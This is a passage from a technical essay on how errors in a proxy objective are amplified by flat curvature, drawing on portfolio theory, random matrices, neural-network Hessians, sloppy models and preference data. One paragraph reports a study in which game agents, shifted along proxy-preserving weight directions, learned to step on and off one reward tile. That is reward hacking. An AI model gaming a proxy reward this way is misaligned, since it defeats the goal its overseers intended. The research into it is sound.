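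Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain why equally weighted portfolios do so well. If a single factor, such as the overall market, drives all expected returns and the remaining risks average out, the equally weighted portfolio approaches the best possible one as the number of assets grows. They assume that equal weights achieve 85% of the best possible Sharpe ratio, which they set at 0.5 a year, close to that of the S&P 500. The basic optimizer then needs more than 3,205 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and more than 6,410 with 50. By their formula, ten years of data on 25 assets would give it only about 27% of the best Sharpe ratio.

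### Replications and challenges

The original data ended in 2004, before the financial crisis and the pandemic. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the tests on six of the data sets with returns up to 2023. Again, no method beat equal weights on every data set and every measure. More methods beat equal weights some of the time than in the original study, which Gelmini and Uberti attribute to more volatile markets. Longer estimation windows and holding periods of a year instead of a month didn't change the overall result.

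Their results for the basic optimizer vary widely. On US industries, its Sharpe ratio was 0.06 a month against 0.22 for equal weights. On a set of 24 portfolios built from characteristics such as company size and past returns, it was 0.42 against 0.19, a highly significant difference. Yet on the same portfolios, its certainty-equivalent return was 0.34% a month against 0.80% for equal weights. The Sharpe ratio doesn't change when an investor doubles every position, so an optimizer can choose a good mix of assets and still take far too much risk.

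*Mean-Variance versus Naïve Diversification: The Role of Mispricing* argues that optimizers should beat equal weights mainly when assets are mispriced. If some assets have higher expected returns than their risk justifies, an optimizer can exploit the mispricing, while equal weighting does not. The paper argues that this advantage can outweigh imprecise estimates, even with many assets, because more assets offer more mispricings. In the formula, mispricing increases S² − s². Yuan and Zhou similarly beat equal weights by adding portfolios that exploit known anomalies or machine-learning forecasts, but they warn that such profits may not last.

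Another response is to estimate fewer parameters. With a known covariance matrix, an extra asset raises the expected loss from estimation by 1/(2AT), so it is worth including only if it raises θ² by more than 1/T. With ten years of monthly data, that threshold is 0.0083. At a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15, θ² is only 0.0225 in total, so at most two assets can each meet the threshold. *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty* (Vanderveken, Lassance and Vrins, 2025) develops a method for choosing the number of assets that maximizes expected utility after accounting for estimation error.

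Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026), in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, reduce the problem further. They note that equal weights do worse than the market when a few large companies come to dominate it, as happens in bubbles. Their investor decides only how to divide his money between the equally weighted portfolio and the market portfolio, which holds each company in proportion to its value. The strategy earned more than either portfolio alone in tests on data from 1995 to 2024 that they had not used to fit it, after trading costs of 0.15% of the amount traded. From a few decades of data, an investor can learn much more about this single monthly decision than about the right weight for every stock.

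## Whether random matrices describe the curvature of real objectives

The random-matrix null model draws H at random, but the relevant H is the one at the best point an optimizer can find, where a random function curves differently than at a typical point.

### The best point of a random landscape

Fyodorov and Le Doussal (2018) calculated the average spectrum of the Hessian at the global minimum of a random function with a very large number of variables, N. They used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. Reversing the sign of their function gives a welfare function with its peak at that minimum, so their Hessian is H as defined here.

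The function combines a bowl and a random surface. The bowl has curvature μ in every direction, which keeps the minimum from lying infinitely far away. The random surface has normally distributed heights that are similar at nearby points, and μc measures how sharply the surface bends.

At a point chosen in advance, the eigenvalues form a semicircle from μ − 2μc to μ + 2μc. With μ = 1.5 and μc = 1, the semicircle runs from −0.5 to 3.5. About 7% of the eigenvalues are negative, so the function bends downward in some directions. It cannot do so at the global minimum. The semicircle has the same width there, but its center moves up from μ to μ + μc²/μ, so the eigenvalues run from 0.17 to 4.17.

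If μ is larger than μc, the function typically has only one minimum, and the lowest eigenvalue approaches (μ − μc)²/μ as N grows. The condition number approaches

((μ + μc)/(μ − μc))²

which is 25 in the example, however many variables there are. This is the formula for a random H with more considerations than choices, with μc/μ in place of √γ.

If μ is smaller than μc, the random surface dominates and the number of minima grows exponentially with N. The lowest eigenvalue then depends on how the surface's height varies over long distances. With short-range correlations, the typical difference in height between two points levels off as the points move apart. With long-range correlations, it keeps growing as a power of the distance, as it does for a random walk. Fyodorov and Le Doussal find a gap between zero and the lowest eigenvalue for short-range correlations, but not for long-range correlations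 or the borderline case, where the squared difference grows like the logarithm of the distance.

Roughly, when correlations are short-range, distant valleys are unrelated, and the deepest one is a separate hollow with definite walls. With long-range correlations, valleys contain smaller valleys, which contain smaller ones still. There are then points almost as good as the best one at every distance from it, and the ground between it and the nearest of them is almost level.

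The gap can be extremely small. In one of their short-range examples, the condition number is 441 when μ is 10% above μc. When μ is 10% below μc, their approximation for small distances from the threshold gives a lowest eigenvalue of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ and a condition number of about 6 million. But these figures assume infinitely many variables. A semicircle has few eigenvalues near its edge, and by a rough count the lowest of a thousand would be near 0.03 with or without a gap. The condition number would then be about 140, far below the 2 × 10⁷ of a square random matrix of that size. The gap would make a visible difference only with billions of variables.

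The average loss stays modest even without a gap between the eigenvalues and zero. When the lower edge of the semicircle is at zero, the mean of 1/λ is twice what it would be if every direction had the average curvature, so a slope error in a random direction causes about twice the loss. However, the average squared shift of the optimum depends on the mean of 1/λ², which grows without limit as N increases.

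When a function has many minima, a small error in the objective can also make a distant minimum appear to be the lowest, and the optimizer then jumps to it. The shift formula doesn't account for these jumps. By Wentworth's bound, the loss is still at most 2ε, but the optimizer's behavior can change a lot.

Curvature also depends on how good a point the optimizer reaches. Fyodorov and Le Doussal describe earlier work on the stationary points of a related random function, the spherical p-spin model. Below a threshold height, these points are minima whose smallest curvature is above zero. That curvature shrinks to zero at the threshold, and above the threshold the points are saddles. So an optimizer that stops at a mediocre point may be in a much flatter region than one that reaches the best point.

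### Trained neural networks

Neural networks provide real objectives to compare with these models. Training a network means adjusting its weights to minimize a loss, which measures its errors on a set of examples. The weights correspond to x, and if the network is small enough, a computer can calculate every entry of the Hessian.

Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, did this for several networks, most of which classify images, with Hessians of up to 20,060 rows. They looked at the spacing between neighboring eigenvalues, after rescaling the spectrum so that the average spacing is 1. For a random symmetric matrix, the spacing s has a density very close to

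(πs/2) exp(−πs²/4)

which is zero at s = 0, so neighboring eigenvalues tend to keep apart. Only 0.8% of spacings are below 0.1. If the eigenvalues fell independently of one another, 9.5% would be. The trained networks matched the random-matrix pattern.

We can't infer from this match how many flat directions a network has, because the rescaling removes the overall shape of the spectrum. Physicists first used random matrices to explain the energy levels of atomic nuclei, whose spacings follow the same law although their overall distribution is not a semicircle. In his thesis, *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, Baskerville (2023) then assumed this local pattern and derived properties of network Hessians from it.

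Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, examined two large image classifiers at the end of training and found that the overall shape of their Hessian spectra did not fit random matrix predictions. Instead of forming a semicircle, the spectra had a few eigenvalues far above the rest and a huge concentration near zero. He also examined the part of the Hessian that has the same form as GᵀG, for which the Marchenko-Pastur law is the natural null model. With ten weights for every data point, that law predicts that 90% of the eigenvalues are exactly zero and that the rest are within a factor of 3.7 of one another, with a wide gap between them and zero. Granziol found no such gap, and most of the nonzero eigenvalues were close to zero.

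The size of the networks can't explain the mismatch, since the eigenvalue distribution of a random matrix with millions of rows should already be close to its limiting shape. Granziol got a better fit from products of random matrices and from random matrices in which most entries are zero. Some theorists had used random symmetric matrices to argue that all the local minima of a large network are about equally good, but he showed that this conclusion depends on the choice of matrix, because the argument fails when a few outlying eigenvalues are added.

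In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with 4,611 parameters to remember the last signal on each of three channels, and calculated all 4,611 eigenvalues for five of them. The eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, without a gap. The effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², equals the number of parameters if all eigenvalues are the same and 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates. It was about 23 for these networks, whereas it would be about 2,300 for a square random matrix of the same size.

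The table shows the share of directions whose curvature is below a given fraction of the largest curvature, alongside the Marchenko-Pastur prediction for a square random matrix.

| Curvature below this fraction of the largest | Trained networks (median) | Square random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.0% | 13% |
| 1/1,000 | 95.8% | 4% |
| 1/100,000 | 79.9% | 0.4% |
| 1/10,000,000 | 36.9% | 0.04% |

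A square random matrix of this size typically has a condition number of about 5 × 10⁸, close to the networks' value of about 10⁹. But the random matrix has only a handful of extremely flat directions, while the networks have thousands. A slope error in a random direction would therefore almost always miss the random matrix's flattest directions, but it would always have a large component along flat directions of the networks.

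Larger networks are flatter, as the amplification argument predicts. Huang and colleagues also trained image classifiers of different widths on tasks with different numbers of categories. The share of flat directions rose with width and fell with the number of categories. In the null model, widening the network is like adding choices, and adding categories is like adding considerations.

These spectra come from a loss that measures how far a network's outputs drift from those of the trained network, not from the training loss. The trained network is an exact minimum of this loss by construction. Training stops before it reaches an exact minimum of the training loss, so that loss still had small but nonzero slopes, and its Hessian had several hundred negative eigenvalues. The shift formula assumes a proper peak of the objective, which corresponds to a minimum of the loss, and training had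 not taken these networks to one.

Moving along a flat direction of the output-matching loss is harmless on the inputs used to measure it, since the outputs there barely change, but it can do harm in ways the measurement leaves out. Huang and colleagues tested agents in a simple boat-racing game whose proxy reward gives 3 points each time the boat enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. They trained ten agents on the true objective, net progress around the track, and all ten learned to follow the track. The researchers then changed the agents' weights step by step along directions that preserved the proxy reward. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single tile, which earns the reward without any progress.

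The same procedure can also find improvements. In a task where artificial flies track an odor to its source, it led to an agent that followed the edge of the odor plume instead of heading straight into it. This agent scored as well as the original in the training conditions and better when the odor was sparse or the wind changed direction.

### Sloppy models in science

Scientific models with many adjustable parameters often have even more regular spectra. A model of how a cell responds to a growth signal, for example, may contain dozens of reaction rates, which researchers adjust until the predictions fit the data. The objective is the misfit, and its Hessian measures how much each combination of rates affects the fit.

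In *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, Waterfall, Casey and colleagues call a model "sloppy" if its eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each direction matters less than the one before by a roughly constant factor. They report that in models with more than eight parameters, the largest eigenvalue is typically over a million times the smallest. Changing such a model's predictions by a fixed amount then requires moving the parameters over a thousand times as far in the flattest direction as in the stiffest.

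One of their examples is a cell-signaling model with 48 parameters and 68 data points. For comparison, they fitted a plane with 48 coefficients to 68 random points, which gives a random matrix of the form GᵀG. The Marchenko-Pastur formula predicts a condition number of about 130 for this matrix, thousands of times smaller than that of a typical sloppy model.

The difference in average loss is just as large. Suppose 48 eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to one millionth. A slope error in a random direction then causes, on average, about 6,700 times the loss it would cause if every direction had the average curvature. For the random matrix with 48 columns and 68 rows, the factor is only 3.6. An analyst who used the random matrix as a guide to the sloppy model would underestimate the average loss by a factor of almost 2,000.

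Sloppiness arises because parameters can compensate for one another. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of several radioactive isotopes, and a physicist tries to infer their decay rates from the total radiation over time. If one isotope decays a little faster and another a little slower, the total barely changes. For two isotopes with decay rates a and b, and parameters measured as logarithms of the rates, the Hessian in Waterfall and colleagues' example has the condition number

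((a + b)² + 4ab)/(a − b)²

The condition number is 17 if one isotope decays twice as fast as the other and 881 if it decays only 10% faster. Adding isotopes raises it even if their decay rates are no more alike. With rates of 1, 2 and 4, it is about 115, and a fourth isotope with a rate of 8 raises it to about 430. For twelve common isotopes, Waterfall and colleagues find a range of 10¹⁰. They stress that this happens even with the correct model and complete data.

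They also offer a general explanation. Suppose all the parameters affect the predictions in the same way, so that swapping any two leaves the predictions unchanged, and their values all lie within a small distance ε of a common value. Then the m-th largest eigenvalue shrinks at least as fast as ε²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾. With ε = 0.1, each eigenvalue is roughly a hundredth of the one before. The argument relies on a conjecture about matrices, which they support with approximate calculations and numerical tests.

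If welfare has this kind of structure, the amplification argument becomes much stronger, because the condition number grows exponentially with the number of nearly interchangeable items, such as the restaurants in a town, instead of in proportion to n². But it is unclear whether welfare has this structure. Waterfall and colleagues' explanation covers models fitted to data, where many parameters must be inferred from one smooth curve. A person's welfare may depend on some items separately.

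*Information geometry for multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews similar spectra in models from many fields, including models of power grids, combustion, the cosmic microwave background and the oxidation of meat. It describes proofs that a wide class of models fitted by least squares must have this kind of hierarchy if their predictions are smooth. A smooth curve has only a few features that matter much, so dozens of parameters control the same few.

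Both papers warn that the eigenvalues depend on how researchers parameterize the model. If they fit a polynomial to data between 0 and 1 and use the coefficients of 1, x, x² and so on as parameters, the Hessian is proportional to the Hilbert matrix, a classic example of ill-conditioning. With only five coefficients, its condition number is about 480,000. If they instead use the coefficients of suitable orthonormal polynomials, the Hessian becomes the identity matrix, which has a condition number of 1.

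The same change of units made the household's objective perfectly conditioned, and here too it moves the problem into the errors. But the pattern isn't entirely an artifact. Quinn and colleagues also measure how far a model's predictions can move in each direction as the parameters take all their possible values. These widths don't depend on the choice of parameters, and they too fall by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next.

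Waterfall and colleagues nevertheless call sloppiness a "saving grace", because a researcher who fits all the parameters to the behavior of the whole system can predict that behavior well while knowing few of the individual values. This is the pattern in which the slope error is proportional to √λ, so flat directions add no more to the loss than stiff ones. They find that measuring each parameter precisely in a separate experiment improves predictions much less efficiently, because small errors in the stiff combinations make the predictions much worse.

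### Data on preferences

AI researchers have also studied the structure of preferences, and their spectra look like evidence about welfare. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) examined moral dilemmas, movies, wines and responses written by language models. A language model converted the description of each option into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers then calculated the covariance matrix of the difference between the embeddings of two randomly chosen options.

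In all four domains, the eigenvalues declined slowly, with no sharp drop separating a few important dimensions from the rest. The researchers also had a language model propose 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "privacy" for the dilemmas or "acidity" for the wines. The table shows how much of the variation these captured and how much the best possible set of the same size would capture, which can be calculated from the ratios the researchers report.

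| Domain | Options | Dimensions | Captured by named dimensions | Captured by best possible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 300 | 10 | 15% | 26% |
| Movies | 100 | 10 | 15% | 31% |
| Wines | 100 | 15 | 17% | 32% |
| Language-model responses | 50 | 15 | 6% | 43% |

No set of 10 or 15 dimensions captured most of the variation. The flat end of these spectra contains little information, though, because the sample is small. A hundred movies can differ in at most 99 independent directions, so at least 3,997 of the 4,096 eigenvalues must be zero.

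More importantly, this matrix is computed without data on human choices, so it describes how the options differ, and people may not care about those differences. Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments illustrate this. About 900 people each made 20 choices between dilemmas or between movies, and the researchers used some of each person's choices to predict the others. The named dimensions captured only about half as much of the variation among the options as the best possible set did, but they predicted choices between movies about as well and choices between dilemmas better.

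A more basic reason the matrix can't be the Hessian of welfare is that Wojtowicz and colleagues assume utility is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. A weighted sum has no curvature, so the Hessian of utility in their model is zero, whatever the covariance matrix looks like.

The covariance matrix C does describe the curvature of a different objective, the one a learner maximizes to estimate the weights. In the standard model of choice, which Wojtowicz and colleagues use, a person picks one option over another with a probability that depends on the difference in utility. If most choices are between options of nearly equal utility, the log-probability of the observed choices has a curvature of about C/4 per choice. After n choices, the errors in the estimated weights have a covariance of about 4C⁻¹/n, so the estimates are least accurate in the directions where the options vary least.

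These inaccurate weights are slope errors in the learned utility function. As with other objectives learned from data, they matter mainly when the options change, for example if an optimizer writes responses that differ from ordinary ones in directions where the data hardly varied. A slowly declining spectrum is therefore mildly reassuring about the errors, but the curvature of welfare remains unknown.

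In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed actual preferences. They took 550,000 pairs of language model responses in which a person or another AI system had marked the better one. For each pair, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then calculated the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of these differences and used each of the first 100 as a separate reward model.

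The first eigenvector alone was about as accurate as a reward model trained in the usual way on the same features. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it scored 73.5% with one base model and 86.9% with another, against 73.3% and 86.2% for the usual method. Most of the other accurate eigenvectors were among the first 40.

Again, an eigenvector's share of the variation did not reliably indicate its importance. With the smaller base model, the tenth eigenvector identified the more humorous response 96% of the time, against 69% for the usual method. With the larger one, the 38th eigenvector was the most accurate on linguistic creativity, at 98%. Picking the best of 100 eigenvectors on a test with as few as about 80 examples inflates these scores, but the best of 100 random guessers would rarely score above 70%.

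The covariance matrix in this method contains little information about what people prefer. If someone had preferred the other response in a pair, the difference z would become −z, but its contribution to the matrix, zzᵀ, would stay the same. The choices affect the matrix only through the average difference, which the method subtracts. Like the matrix of Wojtowicz and colleagues, it mostly describes how responses vary.

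*Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2026) examines how people differ from one another, using 26 months of grocery purchases by 480 US households in 379 food categories. Seror repeatedly drew a sample of each household's purchases and sorted the households into groups whose purchases could all have come from a single utility function. The more often two households were in the same group, the more similar he considered them.

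The main axis of difference between households had about three times the weight of the next, and family size was the characteristic most consistently related to it. When two households were compared only with each other, the average probability that they were compatible was 0.99. But two households were in the same group only 37% of the time, because every household in a group has to be compatible with all the others at once.

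Differences between households do not measure the curvature of any one household's welfare. If all 480 households had identical preferences, they would not differ along any axis, yet each might suffer greatly from a small change in its diet. Two households can also have the same curvature but different ideal diets. The data would then show a large difference between them, but not how much either loses by moving away from its ideal.

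### How to measure the curvature of welfare

Prices offer a direct way to measure H. Suppose each item costs a household slightly more than before, with the increases listed in Δp. If the household values the money it has left at a constant rate, the price rise changes the slope of its objective by −Δp. This is the same calculation as for a slope error, except that the researcher knows its size. The household's best choice shifts by

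δ = −H⁻¹Δp

so the table of responses to every price, with its sign reversed, is H⁻¹.

Suppose the household that divides its money between restaurants and takeaway faces a surcharge on restaurant meals that lowers its welfare by 0.01 points for every $10 of meals. It would spend $5.05 less on restaurants, not counting the surcharge, and $4.95 more on takeaway. The same surcharge on both would reduce spending on each by only 10 cents. A researcher could recover both curvatures, 0.01 and 1, from these responses.

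Such an experiment is most sensitive in flat directions, where slope errors are amplified most. The household responds strongly to a change in relative prices because the direction is flat, so even a rough measurement would detect the response. Responses in stiff directions are smaller and harder to measure, but a slope error of a given size also matters less there.

Economists estimate responses of this kind with demand systems, sets of equations relating purchases of each good to all prices. Estimating the full spectrum requires much independent price variation. With 379 food categories, H has 72,010 distinct entries. If all households faced the same prices each month, 26 months of data would contain at most 25 independent price changes, and the responses to other combinations of price changes would remain unknown. Researchers can fill the gap by assuming that goods fall into groups or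 that distant substitutes don't affect each other, but these assumptions partly determine the small eigenvalues they find. They also have to correct for the loss of purchasing power when a price rises, which changes a household's purchases even of unrelated goods.

Many things that matter to people, such as health, privacy and time with friends, have no price. A researcher could ask people how much of one they would give up for a little more of another, then ask again from a different starting point. Each entry of H is the change in a slope between two such points, so it combines the errors in two answers. For the random objective with a thousand choices and two thousand considerations, the tolerable error in each entry was about 0.0014 of the average curvature, and most people's answers are unlikely to be nearly that precise.

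Noise alone can create apparent flat directions, as it did for the investor who estimated the covariance of 500 uncorrelated assets. A convincing study would therefore estimate H twice, from separate sets of answers or purchases, and check whether the same directions are flat in both. It would compare the spectrum with that of a random matrix of the same dimensions and with the even logarithmic spacing of a sloppy model. To predict a loss, it would also have to measure how wrong an actual proxy is along each eigenvector, since the loss depends on g²/λ and the spectrum contains only λ.

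People's purchases and answers reveal the curvature near the lives they lead now. If an optimizer has a larger action set, its best choice may be far from those lives, where the curvature can be different. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the measurement at the most distant choices that people can still judge.

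## How limits on the available actions bound the damage

The shift formula sets no limit on how far an optimizer can move. It gave a shift of 10 units in the household's flat direction, and 5,000 in the flattest direction of the random objective with a thousand choices. Most real optimizers reach a limit long before moving that far. A household can't spend a negative amount on takeaway, and many investment funds aren't allowed to sell borrowed shares. Such limits shrink the action set and matter most in flat directions, where the formula predicts the largest shifts.

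### A limit in one direction

Take an eigenvector with curvature λ and slope error g, and suppose the choice can move at most R from the true optimum. The proxy's peak is g/λ away. If that is less than R, the optimizer reaches the peak and the loss is g²/(2λ), as before. Otherwise it stops at the limit, where the loss is λR²/2. In either case,

loss = the smaller of g²/(2λ) and λR²/2

As λ rises, g²/(2λ) falls and λR²/2 grows. They are equal at λ = g/R, where the loss reaches its maximum of gR/2. Intermediate curvature is therefore the most harmful, because it is low enough that the optimizer moves the whole distance R and high enough that moving that far does damage. The table uses g = 0.1 and R = 1.

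| Curvature λ | Shift without a limit | Loss without a limit | Shift with the limit | Loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.0005 |

With this limit, the app can move about $7 a month of the household's spending from takeaway to restaurants, instead of about $71. The total loss from the two directions falls from 0.505 to 0.01.

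Kritzman is right about directions where the curvature λ is below g/R. The optimizer moves all the way to the limit R in these directions, so less curvature means less loss. Michaud is right about directions where λ is above g/R, because the optimizer stops before the limit and, for a given slope error g, less curvature means more loss.

Limits also make the random objective with a thousand choices much safer. Suppose the slope error is 0.001 along every eigenvector and the optimizer can move at most one unit along each. Only about 20 of the thousand directions are flat enough for it to hit the limit. The total loss is about 0.013, compared with 2.5 from the flattest direction alone without limits. The limited loss is still about 26 times that of an objective with curvature 1 in every direction, because many directions have low curvature but are not flat enough for the limit to help.

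### Many directions at once

A more general bound follows from the argument behind Wentworth's. The loss can't exceed the difference between the errors at the chosen point and at the true optimum. If the slope error is the same everywhere, that difference is gᵀδ, so

U(x*) − U(x̂) ≤ gᵀδ ≤ |g| × D

where |g| is the length of the slope error and D is the diameter of the action set, the largest distance between any two available choices. Curvature doesn't appear. The bound therefore covers even directions with no curvature at all. If U is quadratic and peaks inside a convex action set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the loss is at most half of gᵀδ, which gives the gR/2 above.

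Both |g| and D can grow with the number of choices, d. The table shows the largest possible loss for a quadratic objective of any curvature when each choice has a slope error of 0.1.

| Limit on movement away from the optimum | Largest loss | One choice | A thousand choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each choice moves at most R = 1 | gRd/2 | 0.05 | 50 |
| The straight-line distance is at most 1 | gR√d/2 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
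| All the moves add up to at most 1 | gR/2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Separate caps on each choice can thus still allow a large total loss, and the possible loss grows in proportion to d. A cap on the sum of all moves avoids this problem, but it also stops the optimizer from making many small improvements at once.

### Investors who can't sell short

Selling short, which means selling borrowed shares, gives a stock a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.95, the investor who overestimated one of two stocks took 81% of his wealth out of the other and lost 0.43 percentage points a year. If the best portfolio has 40% in each stock and he can't sell short, he can take only 40% of his wealth out of the other stock. He then adds 46% to the one he overrates, and his loss falls to 0.14 points a year.

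A ban on short sales works much like a cap on the sum of all moves. If portfolio weights can't be negative or add up to more than 100%, errors in expected returns reduce the portfolio's expected return by at most the largest overestimate plus the largest underestimate. An investor whose estimates are all within one percentage point of the truth gives up at most two percentage points of expected return a year, however many stocks he chooses from and however closely they move together.

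*On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means* (Best and Grauer, 1991) compared optimizers with and without a ban on negative weights. With only a budget constraint, the weights must add up to 100% but can be negative. In that case, the paper's formulas show that the best portfolio's weights, expected return and variance can all be extremely sensitive to the expected returns of individual assets. According to Palczewski and Palczewski, the sensitivity of the weights in these formulas depends on the covariance matrix's smallest eigenvalue and its condition number.

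Best and Grauer then ruled out negative weights, raised one asset's expected return, and recomputed the optimal portfolio. The weights were still extremely sensitive to that return. A surprisingly small increase removed half the securities from the portfolio, yet its expected return and standard deviation hardly changed.

The bound accounts for part of this result. If an investor overestimates one asset's expected return by half a percentage point, the loss is at most half a point times the increase in that asset's weight. The weight can't rise by more than 100 percentage points, so he loses at most half a point, no matter how many other assets he sells. But Best and Grauer changed one expected return at a time, and a real investor misjudges all of them.

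Bengtsson (2003), in *The Impact of Estimation Error on Portfolio Selection*, treated the averages and covariances of ten years of monthly returns on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index as the true values, then distorted them at random 10,000 times. The typical distortion was between 5% and 20% of each value. With no short sales, errors in expected returns cost an investor at most 0.1% in cash-equivalent terms, and errors in covariances cost even less. When each weight could fall to −10%, the largest losses rose to 0.6% for expected returns and 4.5% for covariances.

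The larger positions that short selling allows may explain why the covariances became so much more important. With 30 stocks and a floor of −10%, short positions can reach 290% of wealth and long positions 390%, for a total of 6.8 times wealth, ignoring signs. The largest possible loss from errors in expected returns is proportional to this total. The largest possible loss from errors in covariances is proportional to its square, because each covariance is multiplied by two weights. These largest possible losses therefore rise by factors of about 7 and 46. Bengtsson's largest losses rose by factors of about 6 and at least 45. The close match is probably partly luck, since few investors would take positions as extreme as the floor allows.

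His distortions of expected returns were also mild. A 20% error in an expected return of 1% a month is only 0.2 percentage points, while the standard error from ten years of data on a typical stock is about three times as large. When Bengtsson used realistic errors, the losses from errors in expected returns increased.

### Why a wrong constraint can help

In *Extreme mean-variance solutions*, Grauer (2009) argues that extreme portfolios result less from estimation error than from modeling the problem with only a budget constraint. Green and Hollifield (1992) argue that when one dominant factor drives stock returns, the best portfolios contain very large short positions even if the investor knows every input exactly. If so, banning short sales should make investors worse off, but in practice it often seems to help.

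Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, resolved the puzzle for investors who minimize risk. For each stock i that the ban keeps out of the portfolio, let kᵢ be the stock's estimated covariance with the portfolio minus the portfolio's estimated variance. The larger kᵢ is, the more the investor could reduce estimated variance by shorting a small amount of the stock. For stocks in the portfolio, kᵢ is zero. Jagannathan and Ma prove that the portfolio chosen under the ban would also be optimal without it if the investor first subtracted kᵢ + kⱼ from the estimated covariance of every pair of stocks i and j, and 2kᵢ from each stock's estimated variance.

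The stocks with a large kᵢ are those with high estimated covariances. A very high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, so reducing it usually brings it closer to the truth. Statisticians call this kind of correction shrinkage. Stocks that reach a cap on large holdings tend to have estimated covariances that are too low, and the cap raises them.

Suppose an investor estimates that two stocks have volatilities of 20% and 30% and a correlation of 0.8. Without a ban on short selling, the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk has 124% in the safer stock and −24% in the riskier one. With a ban, it has 100% in the safer stock. The investor would also have put all his money in the safer stock without the ban if he had estimated the riskier stock's volatility at 27% and the correlation at 0.74.

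The table shows the true volatility of each portfolio if the correlation is really 0.7, and if the estimate of 0.8 is correct.

| True correlation | Best possible portfolio | Estimate of 0.8, with the ban | Estimate of 0.8, without the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19.98% | 20.00% | 20.40% |
| 0.8 | 19.52% | 20.00% | 19.52% |

The ban is wrong in both rows, because the best portfolio always has a short position in the riskier stock. At a true correlation of 0.7, that position is only 4% of wealth, so the ban adds almost no risk and prevents a larger mistake. If the estimate is correct, the ban prevents no mistake and raises the risk. A wrong constraint therefore helps only if the errors it blocks would do more harm than the loss of the good choices it blocks.

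Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, in *A Note on "Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios"*, later corrected a proof in the original paper that had omitted a term for caps on large holdings, but the results still hold. One result is that, when returns are normally distributed, the adjusted matrix is the maximum likelihood estimate among covariance matrices whose lowest-risk portfolio obeys the limits. Imposing limits on the portfolio therefore has the same effect as assuming, when estimating the covariances, that the lowest-risk portfolio obeys them.

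### Corners and jumps

Limits on the available actions don't by themselves make an optimizer's choice stable. If the objective is curved, the choice moves gradually as the objective changes. *Sensitivity Analysis for Mean-Variance Portfolio Problems* (Best and Grauer, 1991) shows that as an expected return changes, the optimal portfolio weights change linearly, at rates that shift when a limit starts or stops binding. But if the objective is linear over the action set, its maximum lies at a corner of that set, and a small error can move the choice from one corner to another.

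Suppose the household has set aside exactly $240 a month for eating out, and each $10 it moves from takeaway to restaurants raises its welfare by 0.01 points. The best budget is either all restaurants or all takeaway, and all restaurants is better by 24 × 0.01 = 0.24 points. If an app underrates each $10 of restaurant meals by 0.009 points, it still recommends the right budget, so the error does no harm. If the app underrates them by 0.011 points, it recommends spending the whole $240 on takeaway, which would leave the restaurant owner with none of the money. A difference of 0.002 in the slope error reverses the entire budget, but the household's loss of 0.24 points stays below the general bound of 0.011 × 24 = 0.264.

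Ceria and Stubbs (2006), in *Incorporating Estimation Errors into Portfolio Selection*, give a similar example from finance. An investor maximizes expected return by dividing all his money between two assets, with a limit on his risk relative to a benchmark that holds half in each. If he expects returns of 2.4% and 2.5%, he puts 17% into the first asset and 83% into the second. Swapping the estimates swaps the weights. If the true returns are 2.48% and 2.42%, as the paper assumes, the first portfolio returns only 0.04 percentage points less than the second.

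This investor's portfolio is more stable without the requirement that the weights add up to 100%. The weights then change only from 53% and 78% to 55% and 75%. With both constraints, the available portfolios form a line segment, and the best one is always at one end. With only the risk limit, they fill an ellipse, and the best one moves a short way along its curved edge. Whether limits stabilize an optimizer therefore depends on the shape of the action set as well as its size.

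Moving between corners can also be expensive. Broadie (1993), in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, simulated 24 months of returns on five securities with true expected returns between 0.6% and 2.2% a month. One security had an estimated expected return of 4.2%, but its true expected return was 1.4%. An investor who cared only about expected return would have put everything into it and expected to earn 0.8 percentage points a month less than with the best security. The action set caps this loss at 1.6 points a month, the gap between the best and worst securities, but that is still a large loss of roughly 19 points a year.

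In larger problems, most choices can end up at a limit. *Understanding the Long-Only Minimum Variance Portfolio* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 securities and no short sales, in which the lowest-risk portfolio contains only 65 securities. Errors about the other 935 have no effect unless they are large enough to bring a security into the portfolio. The optimizer has far fewer weights to get wrong, but it still chooses which 65 to hold using error-prone estimates. Small changes in reward can cause similar jumps between corners in a language model's policy.

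### How tight the limits have to be

A limit protects people only if the movement it permits is small relative to what they care about. With a limit of one unit, the takeaway owner loses at most about $7 of the household's $120 a month. With a limit of 17 units, he could lose all of it, and the limit would not affect the app, which would stop at 10 units anyway. The resource limit in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model was similarly loose because it let every omitted attribute fall to its minimum.

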